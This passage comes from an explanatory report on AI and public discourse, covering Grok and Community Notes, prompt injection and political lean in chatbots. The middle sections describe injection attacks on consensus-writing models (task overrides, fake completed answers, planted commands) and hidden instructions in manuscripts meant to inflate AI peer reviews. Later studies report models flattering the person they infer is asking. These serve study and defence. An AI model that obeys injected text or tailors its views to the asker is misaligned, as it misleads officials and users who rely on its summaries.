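X also has a slower fact-checking system, Community Notes, that doesn't rely on one model's judgment. Volunteers write short corrections to posts, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note under a post only if raters who have usually disagreed with each other in the past agree that it's helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write notes, but humans still decide which ones appear. Human Progress reprints the abstract of a paper on a three-month field test of one such system. The system searches the web and X, examines text, images and video, and then drafts a note.

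Raters do accept AI-written notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that AI systems wrote an average of 11% of all notes rated helpful in December 2025 and about 18% in the first weeks of January 2026. These figures don't show how many AI-written notes failed, and a system could also reach 18% by submitting thousands of mediocre notes. A helpful rating doesn't prove that a note is accurate either, although people on both sides would have to believe a false note for it to get one. Helpful ratings are hard to get. Of 8,018 notes on posts that users had asked Grok about in spring 2025, when all the note writers were human, raters found only 18.8% helpful.

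This safeguard makes the system slow and leaves most posts without a note. Wack and Warren's main sample consists of 29,294 posts that someone had asked Grok about. Only 3.3% of them had a displayed note, and the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. AI writers can speed up the drafting, but a note still has to wait for enough raters. Judging by Bobek and colleagues' figures, political posts had about 29% lower odds of getting a helpful note than otherwise similar posts, presumably because the two sides seldom agree on one.

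Community Notes also can't be used to confirm that a post is true. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, but X's rules don't allow it to display them. Someone who doubts a real photo from Gaza can get a confirmation from Grok, if it answers correctly, but not from a note under the photo. In the Tehran case, users attached notes to Grok's mistaken reply instead.

Grok and Community Notes sometimes contradict each other. Among posts with both a displayed note and a clear verdict from Grok, Wack and Warren's figures imply that Grok judged about 19% true. More than a third of the notes on the posts Grok judged true only added context or corrected a detail, so in those cases both could be right. That leaves a direct conflict on at most about one in eight of the posts with both. When they do conflict, the note deserves more trust because people who usually disagree have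 approved it, but the person who asked Grok will normally have seen its answer hours before the note appeared.

Grok could use Community Notes as evidence. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined its answers during the June 2025 war. According to Michigan Public, Grok cited Community Notes when it checked claims, which made its answers more consistent, though it still contradicted itself. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* similarly argues for connecting models to a curated database of evidence. Such evidence helps only if somebody has already checked the claim and the model accepts the result. In the Tehran case, Grok did not accept the result even when Bier told it to.

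It also depends on volunteers continuing to write and rate notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch. That trend was drawn from only three months of earlier data, which is a weak basis for blaming Grok. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were no less likely to get a helpful note. But if people stop writing notes because Grok answers faster, Grok will have fewer human corrections to draw on.

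## Prompt injection: one participant who tries to rewrite the group's consensus

A participant who uses prompt injection tries to gain some of the influence over a model that an operator like xAI has through the system prompt. A chapter of the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes a detailed test of what this can do to a group's consensus statement. Gudiño-Rosero and coauthors took real opinions from the Habermas Machine experiment, replaced one opinion in each group with an attack, and checked whether the group's statement changed its position. They tested seven models, compared with three in an earlier version of the chapter, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025).

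### Why a deliberation can't shut out strangers' text

Some attacks on an LLM require special access, such as to its training data or the application's settings. An operator can prevent many of these by restricting that access. Gudiño-Rosero points out that operators can't restrict participants' text in the same way, because the system only works if citizens write something.

The model also can't treat the comments as data that should have no influence on its output. A stranger's email shouldn't affect what an assistant does, but a participant's opinion is supposed to affect the consensus statement, though only as one opinion among several. "No reasonable person could oppose this" is a forceful opinion, but a model might take it as a reason to leave the opponents out.

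An operator could remove the risk of prompt injection by letting participants only vote on fixed statements, not write their own text. But the operator would then lose the reasons behind the votes, and capturing those reasons is the main thing a language model adds.

### The kinds of attack

Some of the team's attacks directly instructed the model to drop its task and take on a new one. Others began with a fake finished answer, so that the original task looked complete, and then set a new one. Each attack pushed for either agreement or disagreement with the proposal.

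The attacks also used five kinds of rhetoric: emotional appeals, invented expert endorsements, invented statistics, plain commands, and claims that the group could never agree. The team wrote eight texts of each kind and used four of each in the test. The kinds overlap, because even the emotional appeals usually ended by telling the model what the statement should conclude.

All of these attacks are in ordinary language that a human moderator could read and recognise. The team didn't test attacks that use strings of code-like text, which mean nothing to a person but can change a model's behaviour.

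### How the experiment worked

The opinions came from the 2023 UK experiment. The team kept 301 questions that began with "Should", such as whether Scotland should become independent. They used 239 to train the defences and 62 for testing. Each question came with three to six opinions.

For each test group, the team made up to 80 altered copies, each with one opinion replaced by an attack. The attack pushed for the same side, agreement or disagreement, as the opinion it replaced. The attacker therefore represents a group member who cheats for their own side, not an outsider who adds an extra text.

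Seven small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Apertus 8B, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3 8B, Gemma E4B, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-4.1 Nano) then wrote consensus statements for the original and the altered groups. A classifier labelled the valence of every opinion and statement as agree, disagree or ambiguous. It was trained on GPT-4o's labels and matched them on 98% of 600 new participant opinions. It may be less accurate on group statements, which are usually more hedged.

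The team used a majority rule to define a group's position. A group holds a position if more than half of its members do. If exactly half agree and fewer than half disagree, the group counts as agreeing, and vice versa. All other groups count as ambiguous. The team kept only cases where the model's statement matched the group's position under this rule before the attack, which left 35,521 pairs of statements. The misalignment rate is the share of these pairs in which the valence changed.

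Suppose five people discuss whether buses should be free. Two agree, two disagree and one is unsure, so the group's position is ambiguous. The model writes that the group is divided. One supporter then submits an attack instead of an opinion, and the model writes that the group wants free buses. The valence has changed from ambiguous to agree, so this pair counts as misaligned. If the valence changes in 48 of the group's 80 altered copies, the misalignment rate is 48 ÷ 80, or 60%. Any change counts, including one opposite to what the attacker wanted.

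### What the attacks changed

| Valence before the attack | Changed to agree when the attack pushed for agreement | Changed to disagree when the attack pushed for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| Disagree | 58% | – |
| Agree | – | 35.3% |

For all seven models, ambiguous statements were the easiest to change. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that one hostile text can change the model's output when a group is closely divided because the majority is weak. Such groups are also where someone has the most reason to cheat and where officials most need to know that opinion is divided.

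Some of the statements might have changed without an attack, since a model can write something different whenever its input changes. When attacks pushed for agreement, 79.2% of the ambiguous statements became agreeing. When attacks pushed for disagreement, at most 50.8% can have become agreeing, because 49.2% became disagreeing. The share that became agreeing therefore differed by at least 28 percentage points depending on the attacker's side, which is hard to explain by the model's inconsistency.

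Injections that gave plain commands or claimed that agreement was impossible changed the most statements. Those that used emotional appeals or invented experts and statistics changed fewer. This ranking is approximate, because Gudiño and colleagues found that the effect of each kind of rhetoric varied widely. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the models are vulnerable mainly because they confuse participants' text with the operator's instructions, and less because they are open to persuasion. This fits David C's explanation of why injection works.

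In the three models from the earlier version, statements on education and the environment also changed more easily than those on public institutions, taxes and spending, especially in evenly divided groups.

### Which parties would gain

The team also looked at which political parties the attacks would benefit, although no party took part in the original discussions. They had GPT-4.1 Mini label 15 UK parties as for or against each proposal, based on their 2024 manifestos, wherever the manifesto took a position. In nearly all the models, attacks that favoured right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives, Reform UK and the Democratic Unionist Party, changed more statements than attacks that favoured left-wing pro-independence parties, such as the Scottish National Party and Sinn Féin.

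This asymmetry could come from a right-wing bias in the models or from the participants' own opinions. An attack can't change a statement that already takes the attacker's side. According to the manifesto labels, the Green Party wants the government to invest more in making renewable energy cheaper and Reform UK doesn't. If most of a group also wants this, only an attack for Reform UK's position can reverse the group's statement. If participants sided with the left-wing parties more often, the asymmetry would appear even in a politically neutral model.

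In the earlier version, Gudiño and colleagues found the asymmetry mainly in groups that leaned strongly one way. That supports this explanation, because an attack for the majority's side has little to change in such groups. To test for bias in the models, the researchers could compare only attacks that push against a group's original position, in equally divided groups.

Some of the manifesto labels are also odd. They list the Conservatives as supporting government payment for healthcare and education but opposing free healthcare for all citizens. A manifesto can support one wording of a proposal and not another, but some of these labels may be wrong.

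Whatever the cause, cheats on the right would have gained more than cheats on the left from the same attacks on these questions. An operator who tests a system with attacks from only one side could miss this difference.

### Three layers of defence

The team then tried to protect Llama-3.1-8B by adding one defence at a time.

| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector deletes the attacks | 47.7% |
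| The model also receives opinions in a structured form | 41.6% |
| The model also learns to count positions before writing | 20.2% |

The detector was GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an open model that checks texts against a written policy. Under this policy, it flagged any text it judged to be written to influence the AI or to have other people's opinions ignored. Software replaced each flagged text with the words "Opinion Deleted". The detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and flagged none of the genuine opinions.

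The second layer kept the participants' own words away from the model that wrote the statement. That model instead received a label for each opinion (agree, disagree or ambiguous) and a few bullet points with the person's reasons, written by GPT-4.1 Nano. This gives an attacker less control over the words that reach the final model. But the bullet points can lose nuance or include hallucinated reasons that the person never gave, and an attack could still survive the rewriting.

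For the third layer, the team trained the model to list each participant's position, count them and apply the majority rule before writing the statement. During training, the model wrote six answers to each prompt. Each answer earned points for using the required format, resembling the statement written without an attack, and matching the majority. The training then made high-scoring answers more likely.

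Two methods from security research, which train a model to resist injected instructions, left the misalignment rate at 46% to 47%, about the same as the detector alone. Another test kept the first two layers but replaced the training with a calculator, which the untrained model used to count positions. The rate was 29.6%, compared with 41.6% for the first two layers alone.

Even with the full defence, attacks made between 27% and 29% of disagreeing statements ambiguous. Ambiguous statements stayed ambiguous in more than 75% of cases, even though the team had excluded such cases from training because they made it unstable. However, 21.1% of them changed to agreement under attacks that pushed for *disagreement*, so the model seems to have reported agreement where it should have reported a division.

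### Why catching almost every attack wasn't enough

Deleting 99.3% of the attacks lowered the misalignment rate by only about ten points. If almost no attacks reached the model, they can't have caused most of the remaining changes.

The most likely cause is that Llama-3.1-8B is bad at identifying the majority position. Gudiño-Rosero reports that 63.1% of its statements missed that position even without an attack. The experiment included only groups where the model had been right the first time, but some of those successes must have been luck. Deleting one opinion changed the prompt, so the model could get the majority position wrong on the second attempt.

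As a rough calculation, if every success had been luck, the model would match the majority again only 36.9% of the time, and the misalignment rate would be 63.1% without any attacker. Some successes were surely more than luck, so the real rate without an attacker must be lower, but it could still be high enough to explain the 47.7% that remained after detection. A test that replaced one opinion with a harmless text would show how many changes come from the model's unreliability and how many from the attack.

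Deleting an attack also deletes the attacker's opinion, which can change the correct consensus statement even though the attack has failed. In the bus example, removing the cheating supporter leaves one person in favour, two against and one unsure. Exactly half of the group now disagrees and fewer agree, so the majority rule gives "disagree" instead of "ambiguous". The team recalculated the majority without the deleted text, so this change shouldn't explain the remaining errors. In real use, cheats who are caught lose their say, as do honest people whose opinions the detector wrongly deletes.

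### The cost when nobody attacks

The full defence also changed about 15% of statements in groups that nobody had attacked. Most of these changes are probably new errors, because the comparison presumably includes only groups where the ordinary model had matched the majority. If it included other groups, a model that had learned to count would have corrected far more than 15% of the statements.

Whether the defence is worth using depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 such groups and ten contain an attack. At the rates in the experiment, the full defence prevents about four changed statements in the attacked groups and changes about 149 statements in the other 990 groups. It prevents more changes than it causes only if attackers target more than about 28% of groups.

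This calculation understates the benefit of learning to count in two ways. An attacker chooses which way a statement changes, so one successful attack can do more harm than one random error. The calculation also leaves out the groups where the ordinary model missed the majority. For Llama-3.1-8B these were most of the groups, and learning to count should help there even without an attacker. Still, an operator worried only about attacks would do better to start with the detector, since it deleted no genuine opinions in the experiment.

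In the earlier version, even when there was no attack, the defence changed some statements. It changed fewer than 20% for most kinds of group, but more than half for groups with an average position of about −0.5, on a scale from −1 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement). Gudiño and colleagues describe these positions as the most contested, but a group with three people against and one in favour also averages −0.5, and that isn't a close split. It is unclear why the defence changed so many of these groups' statements.

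### Should the statement follow the majority?

By the team's rule, 56.2% of the Habermas Machine's own statements didn't match the majority's view. This isn't an error rate, because a consensus statement doesn't have to report that view. If a group splits three to two, a good statement might set out both sides or propose something all five can accept. The classifier could label such a statement ambiguous, and the rule would then count it as a mismatch.

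The strongest defence in the experiment therefore partly changes the model's task. A model that has to report the majority opinion is harder to manipulate, but it has less freedom to look for common ground. The training prompt still requires it to include arguments from all the valid opinions, but the conclusion has to follow the count. Gudiño-Rosero suggests testing other rules, such as requiring a larger majority. Under a two-thirds rule, for instance, a three-to-two split would count as ambiguous, so more groups would fall into the category that the team left out of the training.

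### What a more determined attacker could do

The test was easy for the detector because its policy described the kinds of attack the team had written. An attacker can download GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and rewrite an attack until the model no longer detects it. Gudiño-Rosero considers this a basic limit of any published detector, and warns that good results on current attacks don't guarantee protection against future ones.

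The policy could also cause problems for honest participants, because it prohibits them from mentioning AI, prompts or any technical process involved in the system. Nobody had a reason to mention these when the topic was free school meals or nuclear power. In a consultation on AI regulation, a strict reading of the rule could delete a large share of the genuine opinions, and the detector might raise its first false alarms.

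In another respect, the experiment was easier for the attacker than a real session would be, because each model wrote one statement and nobody could object to it. In the full Habermas Machine, the other four members of a group could vote down a statement that ignored them. This protection is imperfect, since the same attack can affect every candidate statement, but it can still work when nobody recognises the attack. When a summary of thousands of comments goes straight to officials, the commenters have no chance to vote it down.

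Gudiño-Rosero proposes two designs to limit the damage, but neither has been tested yet. In the first, participants choose among summaries of the opinions before the model writes the final statement. In the second, a model writes statements for small local groups and then combines them, so that an attack in one group directly affects only that group's statement.

### How well the strongest models resist injection

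All seven models in the experiment were small. Models from the leading developers resist injection much better in those developers' own tests. The figures below are the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model and test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
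| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, using a browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect injection | 2.87% |

VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 from the model's February 2026 system card. They apply without extra safeguards; with safeguards, the figure for the 200th attempt was 57.1%. The results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from The Decoder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes that model as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

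The GPT-6 Sol rows are 100% minus the robustness scores that OpenAI published in October 2026, which were 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. In an indirect one, the attack is inside material that the model reads while working for someone else. A comment in a consultation is closer to an indirect injection, so the 97.13% score is the relevant one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model also failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

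A low failure rate can still be a problem when many people can try. If each indirect attack has a 2.87% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts have about a 77% chance of at least one success. But attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one attack tends to resist similar ones. For Opus 4.6, the chance of at least one success was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, whereas with independent attempts it would have passed 99% by the 24th. The risk from 50 attempts on GPT-6 Sol is therefore probably well below 77%, though higher than the risk from one.

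The developers' tests differ too much to rank their models fairly. VentureBeat compared their disclosures in June 2026 and found that Anthropic had reported results for four kinds of task and for repeated attempts, OpenAI had given a single score for one kind of task, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to consensus statements. They mostly concern agents that use tools, browsers and computers, and a successful attack on such an agent typically makes it do something its user never asked for. In a deliberation, an attack can succeed just by making a divided group sound slightly more united. A model that never follows a malicious link might still give too much weight to a forceful comment. Testing this would require repeating the consensus experiment with a frontier model.

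The Decoder also notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. This is consistent with the proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that don't separate instructions from data. The recent figures show, however, that developers can make attacks much rarer.

### Hidden instructions in papers sent for peer review

Authors of scientific papers have already tried prompt injection on AI judges. Some reviewers use LLMs to assess papers, and in 2025 reports emerged that authors were hiding instructions in their manuscripts to get better reviews. Human readers don't notice the hidden text, but it reaches the model when a program extracts the text from the file. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites results in which such manipulation raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

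Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested prompt injection on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Several models reviewed each paper with and without an attack. Very simple injections pushed acceptance rates as high as 100%. But many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of the papers even without an attack, so injection could raise their acceptance rates only slightly.

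*Publish to Perish* (2025) ran into the same problem in a small first test, which gave GPT-4o two rejected papers five times with a crude instruction inserted to write only a positive review. The test couldn't show that the instruction worked, because the reviews were already very positive without it. GPT-4o also ignored the request to leave out the papers' weaknesses. But the literature review in *ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study of 26 rejected papers in which well-crafted hidden prompts reliably changed the tone of reviews by commercial models.

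The reviewer's own instructions can also help. In an informal test described in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts*, hidden text had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked the model for critical comments. A journal could easily adopt this instruction, but a consultation can't ask its model to be negative about everyone's opinion.

Hidden text should be easier to catch than the attacks in the consensus experiment. Software can compare what a person sees on the page with what the model receives, and any hidden instruction shows up as a difference. A consultation that accepts uploaded documents could run the same check. The check wouldn't catch an attack typed openly into a comment box, because the model receives the same words that people see.

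## Political leaning: what chatbots answer to policy questions

A chatbot can favour one political side even when nobody has attacked it or given it a partisan persona. The most direct way to test for this is to ask it about policy and see which side's arguments it gives. Most people who have tried this found that chatbots lean left, but how far depends heavily on how one asks.

### The Washington Post test

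In June 2026, the Washington Post published a widely shared test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). Schaul asked six models 30 questions about US politics, such as whether to keep the death penalty or abolish the electoral college. The instructions limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for all six models.

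| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Number out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 21 |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 2 |

The gap between Claude and Grok is a single answer, which means very little, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini are 22 answers apart.

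GPT-5.5 gave exclusively right-leaning arguments once, and Gemini never did. Grok did so more often than any other model, but less often than it gave exclusively left-leaning ones. Arya also leaned left, although the right-wing social network Gab says it built the model with "Christian values and conservative principles".

Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the Post asked every question five times. A small OpenAI model, which had agreed with the reporter's own labels in 98% of cases, scored the repeats. The shares stayed fairly stable, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance, but repeating the same questions doesn't show how the models would answer other wordings.

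OpenAI told the Post it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, which usually has more room for context. The companies behind Grok, DeepSeek and Arya didn't respond.

### What the word limit did

An independent replication on LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, supports the Post's numbers but not its interpretation of them. The author got similar results with the same instructions, then removed the instructions in stages.

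| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One fringe question was whether the US should use its military to conquer territory for resources. About 19 of the 30 questions seem to have met both thresholds. The figures imply that GPT-5.5 still gave only left-leaning arguments about 65% of the time on the other 11. Much of its remaining one-sidedness therefore came from questions that don't divide the two parties the way the Post's scoring assumes.

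But answers that mention both sides can still consistently favour the left. The author had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, check the answers to the remaining questions for this. They found at least a slight preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. On a separate measure of overall leaning, only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers were solidly left. GPT-5.5 still leans left when it has room to write, but more mildly.

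It's hard to know how far to trust these judges. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning, which would exaggerate the lean. But judges that share GPT-5.5's lean could overlook some of it.

Even the instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to make answers more one-sided, perhaps because essays usually argue for something, though this difference was within the margin of error. Few people ask a chatbot for 30-word answers, but LLM facilitators do write short messages, and the one in the hiring experiment had to stay under 75 words. The Post's test may therefore be more relevant to facilitators than to ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

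### What American readers perceived

The Post took its questions from a 2025 study by political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, in which the public judged the answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers by 24 models on 30 topics. The answers were longer than those in the Post's test, and the readers didn't know which model had written them.

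The study measured slant as readers perceived it. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer explains that readers compared two answers and said which was more biased, or whether both or neither were. They then said in which direction. OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17 towards the Democrats, and readers saw it lean that way on 27 of the 30 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, with no perceived slant on 21 topics. If each judgment counted as −1, 0 or 1, an average of −0.17 would mean that, in every 100 judgments, 17 more found a Democratic slant than a Republican one.

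*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. The Democrats' ratings are better evidence of a slant, since Republicans might see a left slant in anything that disagrees with them.

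One question was whether to keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness" and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning. A Gemini answer set out both sides, and readers saw it as neutral. They saw an answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

The researchers also told the models to be neutral. The new answers contained more words like "complex" and "balance". Readers found them less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them. A short instruction can therefore change how an answer comes across, but the arguments themselves may not have become fairer, since cautious wording alone could make an answer seem more neutral.

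In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run. By late summer 2025, Grok had become the model that readers saw as furthest left, although Musk had promised to make it politically neutral. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five main models. Readers from both parties rated unslanted answers higher than answers slanted towards their own side.

The Post and this study both found OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least. But the 2025 readers rated DeepSeek's models about neutral on average, while the Post found DeepSeek's newer model nearly as one-sided as GPT-5.5. Either DeepSeek's models changed or the 30-word limit affected them more.

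### Voting-advice questionnaires

A voting-advice questionnaire compares a person's answers with the positions of real parties, so nobody has to decide which arguments count as left-wing. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat has 38 statements that parties and voters can agree with, disagree with or stay neutral on. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave the version for the 2025 federal election to several open models.

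They first calculated how far each model agreed with each party. Matching answers to a statement counted as 1, opposite answers as 0, and a neutral answer paired with a yes or no as one half. They then used these figures to allocate seats in an imaginary parliament, with the parties placed at equal steps from −1 (Die Linke) to 1 (the AfD). Suppose a model agrees 70% with Die Linke, 65% with the Social Democrats, 65% with the Greens, 45% with the Christian Democrats and 35% with the AfD. If seats are proportional to agreement, the model's average position is −45 ÷ 280, or 16% to the left. This method compresses the scale, so even a model that agrees with Die Linke twice as often as with the AfD scores fairly close to zero.

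All the models leaned left. The lean averaged 9% for the smallest models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion, and 22% for the largest. But the largest group seems to consist of just two versions of Llama, so the link with size could be specific to that family. The scale also has an odd midpoint, because the researchers followed the seating order in parliament and put the Greens at zero.

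In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the Swiss questionnaire Smartvote and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of parliament. The models clustered tightly to the left of the parliament's centre. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing SVP. Barmettler also cites research by others in which a model's size did not predict its political position.

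David Rozado's studies also found left-leaning positions across 15 political-orientation tests and 24 models, according to Barmettler's review. A report for the Manhattan Institute combines such tests with other methods, such as measuring how positively models write about politicians from each side.

Most chatbots don't seem to follow political shifts in Washington. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed significantly. Chatbots from conservative social networks performed unevenly.

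### Real referendums

The left lean disappeared when Barmettler gave models a more concrete task. The study took the short summaries of 48 federal proposals from the booklets the Swiss government sends citizens before a vote, gave them to nine leading models, and told the models to answer only yes or no. Gemini refused nearly all of them, so the results cover the other eight models.

On the questionnaire, the models agreed less with parties further to the right, with an average correlation of −0.77. On the referendums, the correlation was +0.34, though not significant for any single model, and most models agreed most with parties of the centre or centre-right. The models favoured the Social Democrats over the centrist party Die Mitte by 4 percentage points on the questionnaire, but favoured Die Mitte by 22 points on the referendums.

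Part of the explanation is that some models reject almost every proposal. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, and it rejected progressive and conservative ones about equally often. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that usually votes against change will disagree with them more.

Memorised results may also be part of the explanation. GPT-5.4's answers matched the Swiss majority in 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 closest. It's hard to see how it could do that from a short summary unless the results were in its training data. Barmettler argues that memorised outcomes wouldn't explain the move to the centre. But if centrist parties are usually on the winning side, a model that repeats the results will usually agree with them. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy for votes held after a model's release, but only two models had at least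 eight such votes, and neither was GPT-5.4.

The referendums are therefore a good reason to doubt that a questionnaire predicts a model's decisions, but weaker evidence that the models are centrists.

### Longer role-play and longer texts

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tests models in discussions that develop, whereas a questionnaire takes one answer at a time. Eight models went through 20 role-play scenarios, on subjects such as a minimum wage rise, with four stages of increasing pressure to take a side. Three judge models scored the answers for ten values, and the researchers combined the scores into a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Two of the judges, Grok-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also among the models tested.

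Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero. Some of Grok's figures differ between the paper's text and tables. The pressure made the models take firmer positions, but their average political score moved by less than one point from the first stage to the last.

However, the scale itself leans left. The judges scored a deliberately balanced answer 15.5 points to the left, probably because the scale counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing value and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one, so careful hedging moves a model's score left. After subtracting 15.5 points from every score, the seven models still lean left, but Claude's score falls from about 25 to 9.

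The models also gave some conservative answers. None of them supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools, for example.

Models rank differently on writing tasks. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 proposals from the Swedish election campaign. A clear majority of GPT's texts were balanced or neutral on 77 proposals, while Grok's mostly supported the proposal on 50. GPT had been the most one-sided model in the Post's test. The Swedish study doesn't contradict the Post on political direction, because it measured whether a text supports a proposal, and the proposals came from both left and right. The comparison does show that a model can be one-sided in 30 words and balanced at greater length.

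Grok's political leaning is the hardest to determine. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports mixed evidence, with Grok leaning left like the other models in some tests but being the only one of eight to lean right in another. xAI has changed Grok repeatedly, so the results may differ because the tests used different versions.

For the other models, nearly every method that measures left and right shows at least a mild left lean in their default answers. The Swiss referendums are the clear exception. Most models therefore appear to lean progressive when asked for their views, but they would not necessarily take the progressive side in every decision.

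### Forced choices

Many of these tests don't let the model stay neutral. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 earlier studies that used the Political Compass Test and found that ten used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four options. Without such a prompt, one version of GPT-3.5 picked an option for only 1 of the 62 statements. In a sample of the answers that didn't pick one, 63% gave arguments for both sides. Röttger and colleagues object that forcing a choice from a model that normally avoids taking sides doesn't reveal an opinion it already had.

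The format also changed the answers. On roughly a third of the statements, GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model mostly agreed with the statement in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with it when they had to write a text with a clear stance. On economic questions, about two-thirds of these changes moved the answer to the right.

Studies without forced choices also find a lean. In the perceived-slant study, readers judged ordinary written answers. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) mostly let models answer freely, used items from the World Values Survey and tried 30 versions of each prompt. They also included a politically reversed version of each statement, so that a model that agreed with everything would not look biased. They found that the Political Compass exaggerated the bias of some models, such as GPT-3.5, but that the models trained to follow instructions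 still leaned left.

A forced choice may also be realistic for some jobs. A chatbot asked about immigration can give both sides, but a moderator has to either remove a post about it or leave it up.

### Rewording, and who seems to be asking

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the political position a model's answers express. GPT-3.5 scored much closer to the centre of the Political Compass when Röttger and colleagues asked how it "perceives" a statement than when they told it to state its opinion. The differences between wordings were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same map.

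But neither of the two models tested with reworded questions ever left the libertarian-left quarter of the map. If the answers were only noise, they should have landed on the right sometimes. The instability makes it hard to say how far left a model is, but it doesn't explain why the model is on the left.

Politically loaded words have a more predictable effect. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions in two versions, for instance with "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The models' answers moved towards the side that uses the term. Changing the words reversed a model's position in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones.

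This study is one of the few that include models released since the Post's test. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in at most 0.9%. Both are among their companies' smaller models, and the study measures shifts in their positions rather than their initial leaning. A reader commenting on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports that GPT-5.6 is the furthest left of all models on an ongoing Political Compass benchmark, so the lean seems to have continued after GPT-5.5.

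A model may also adapt its answers to the person who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans, and changed only how the asker introduced themselves.

| The asker says they are | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats |
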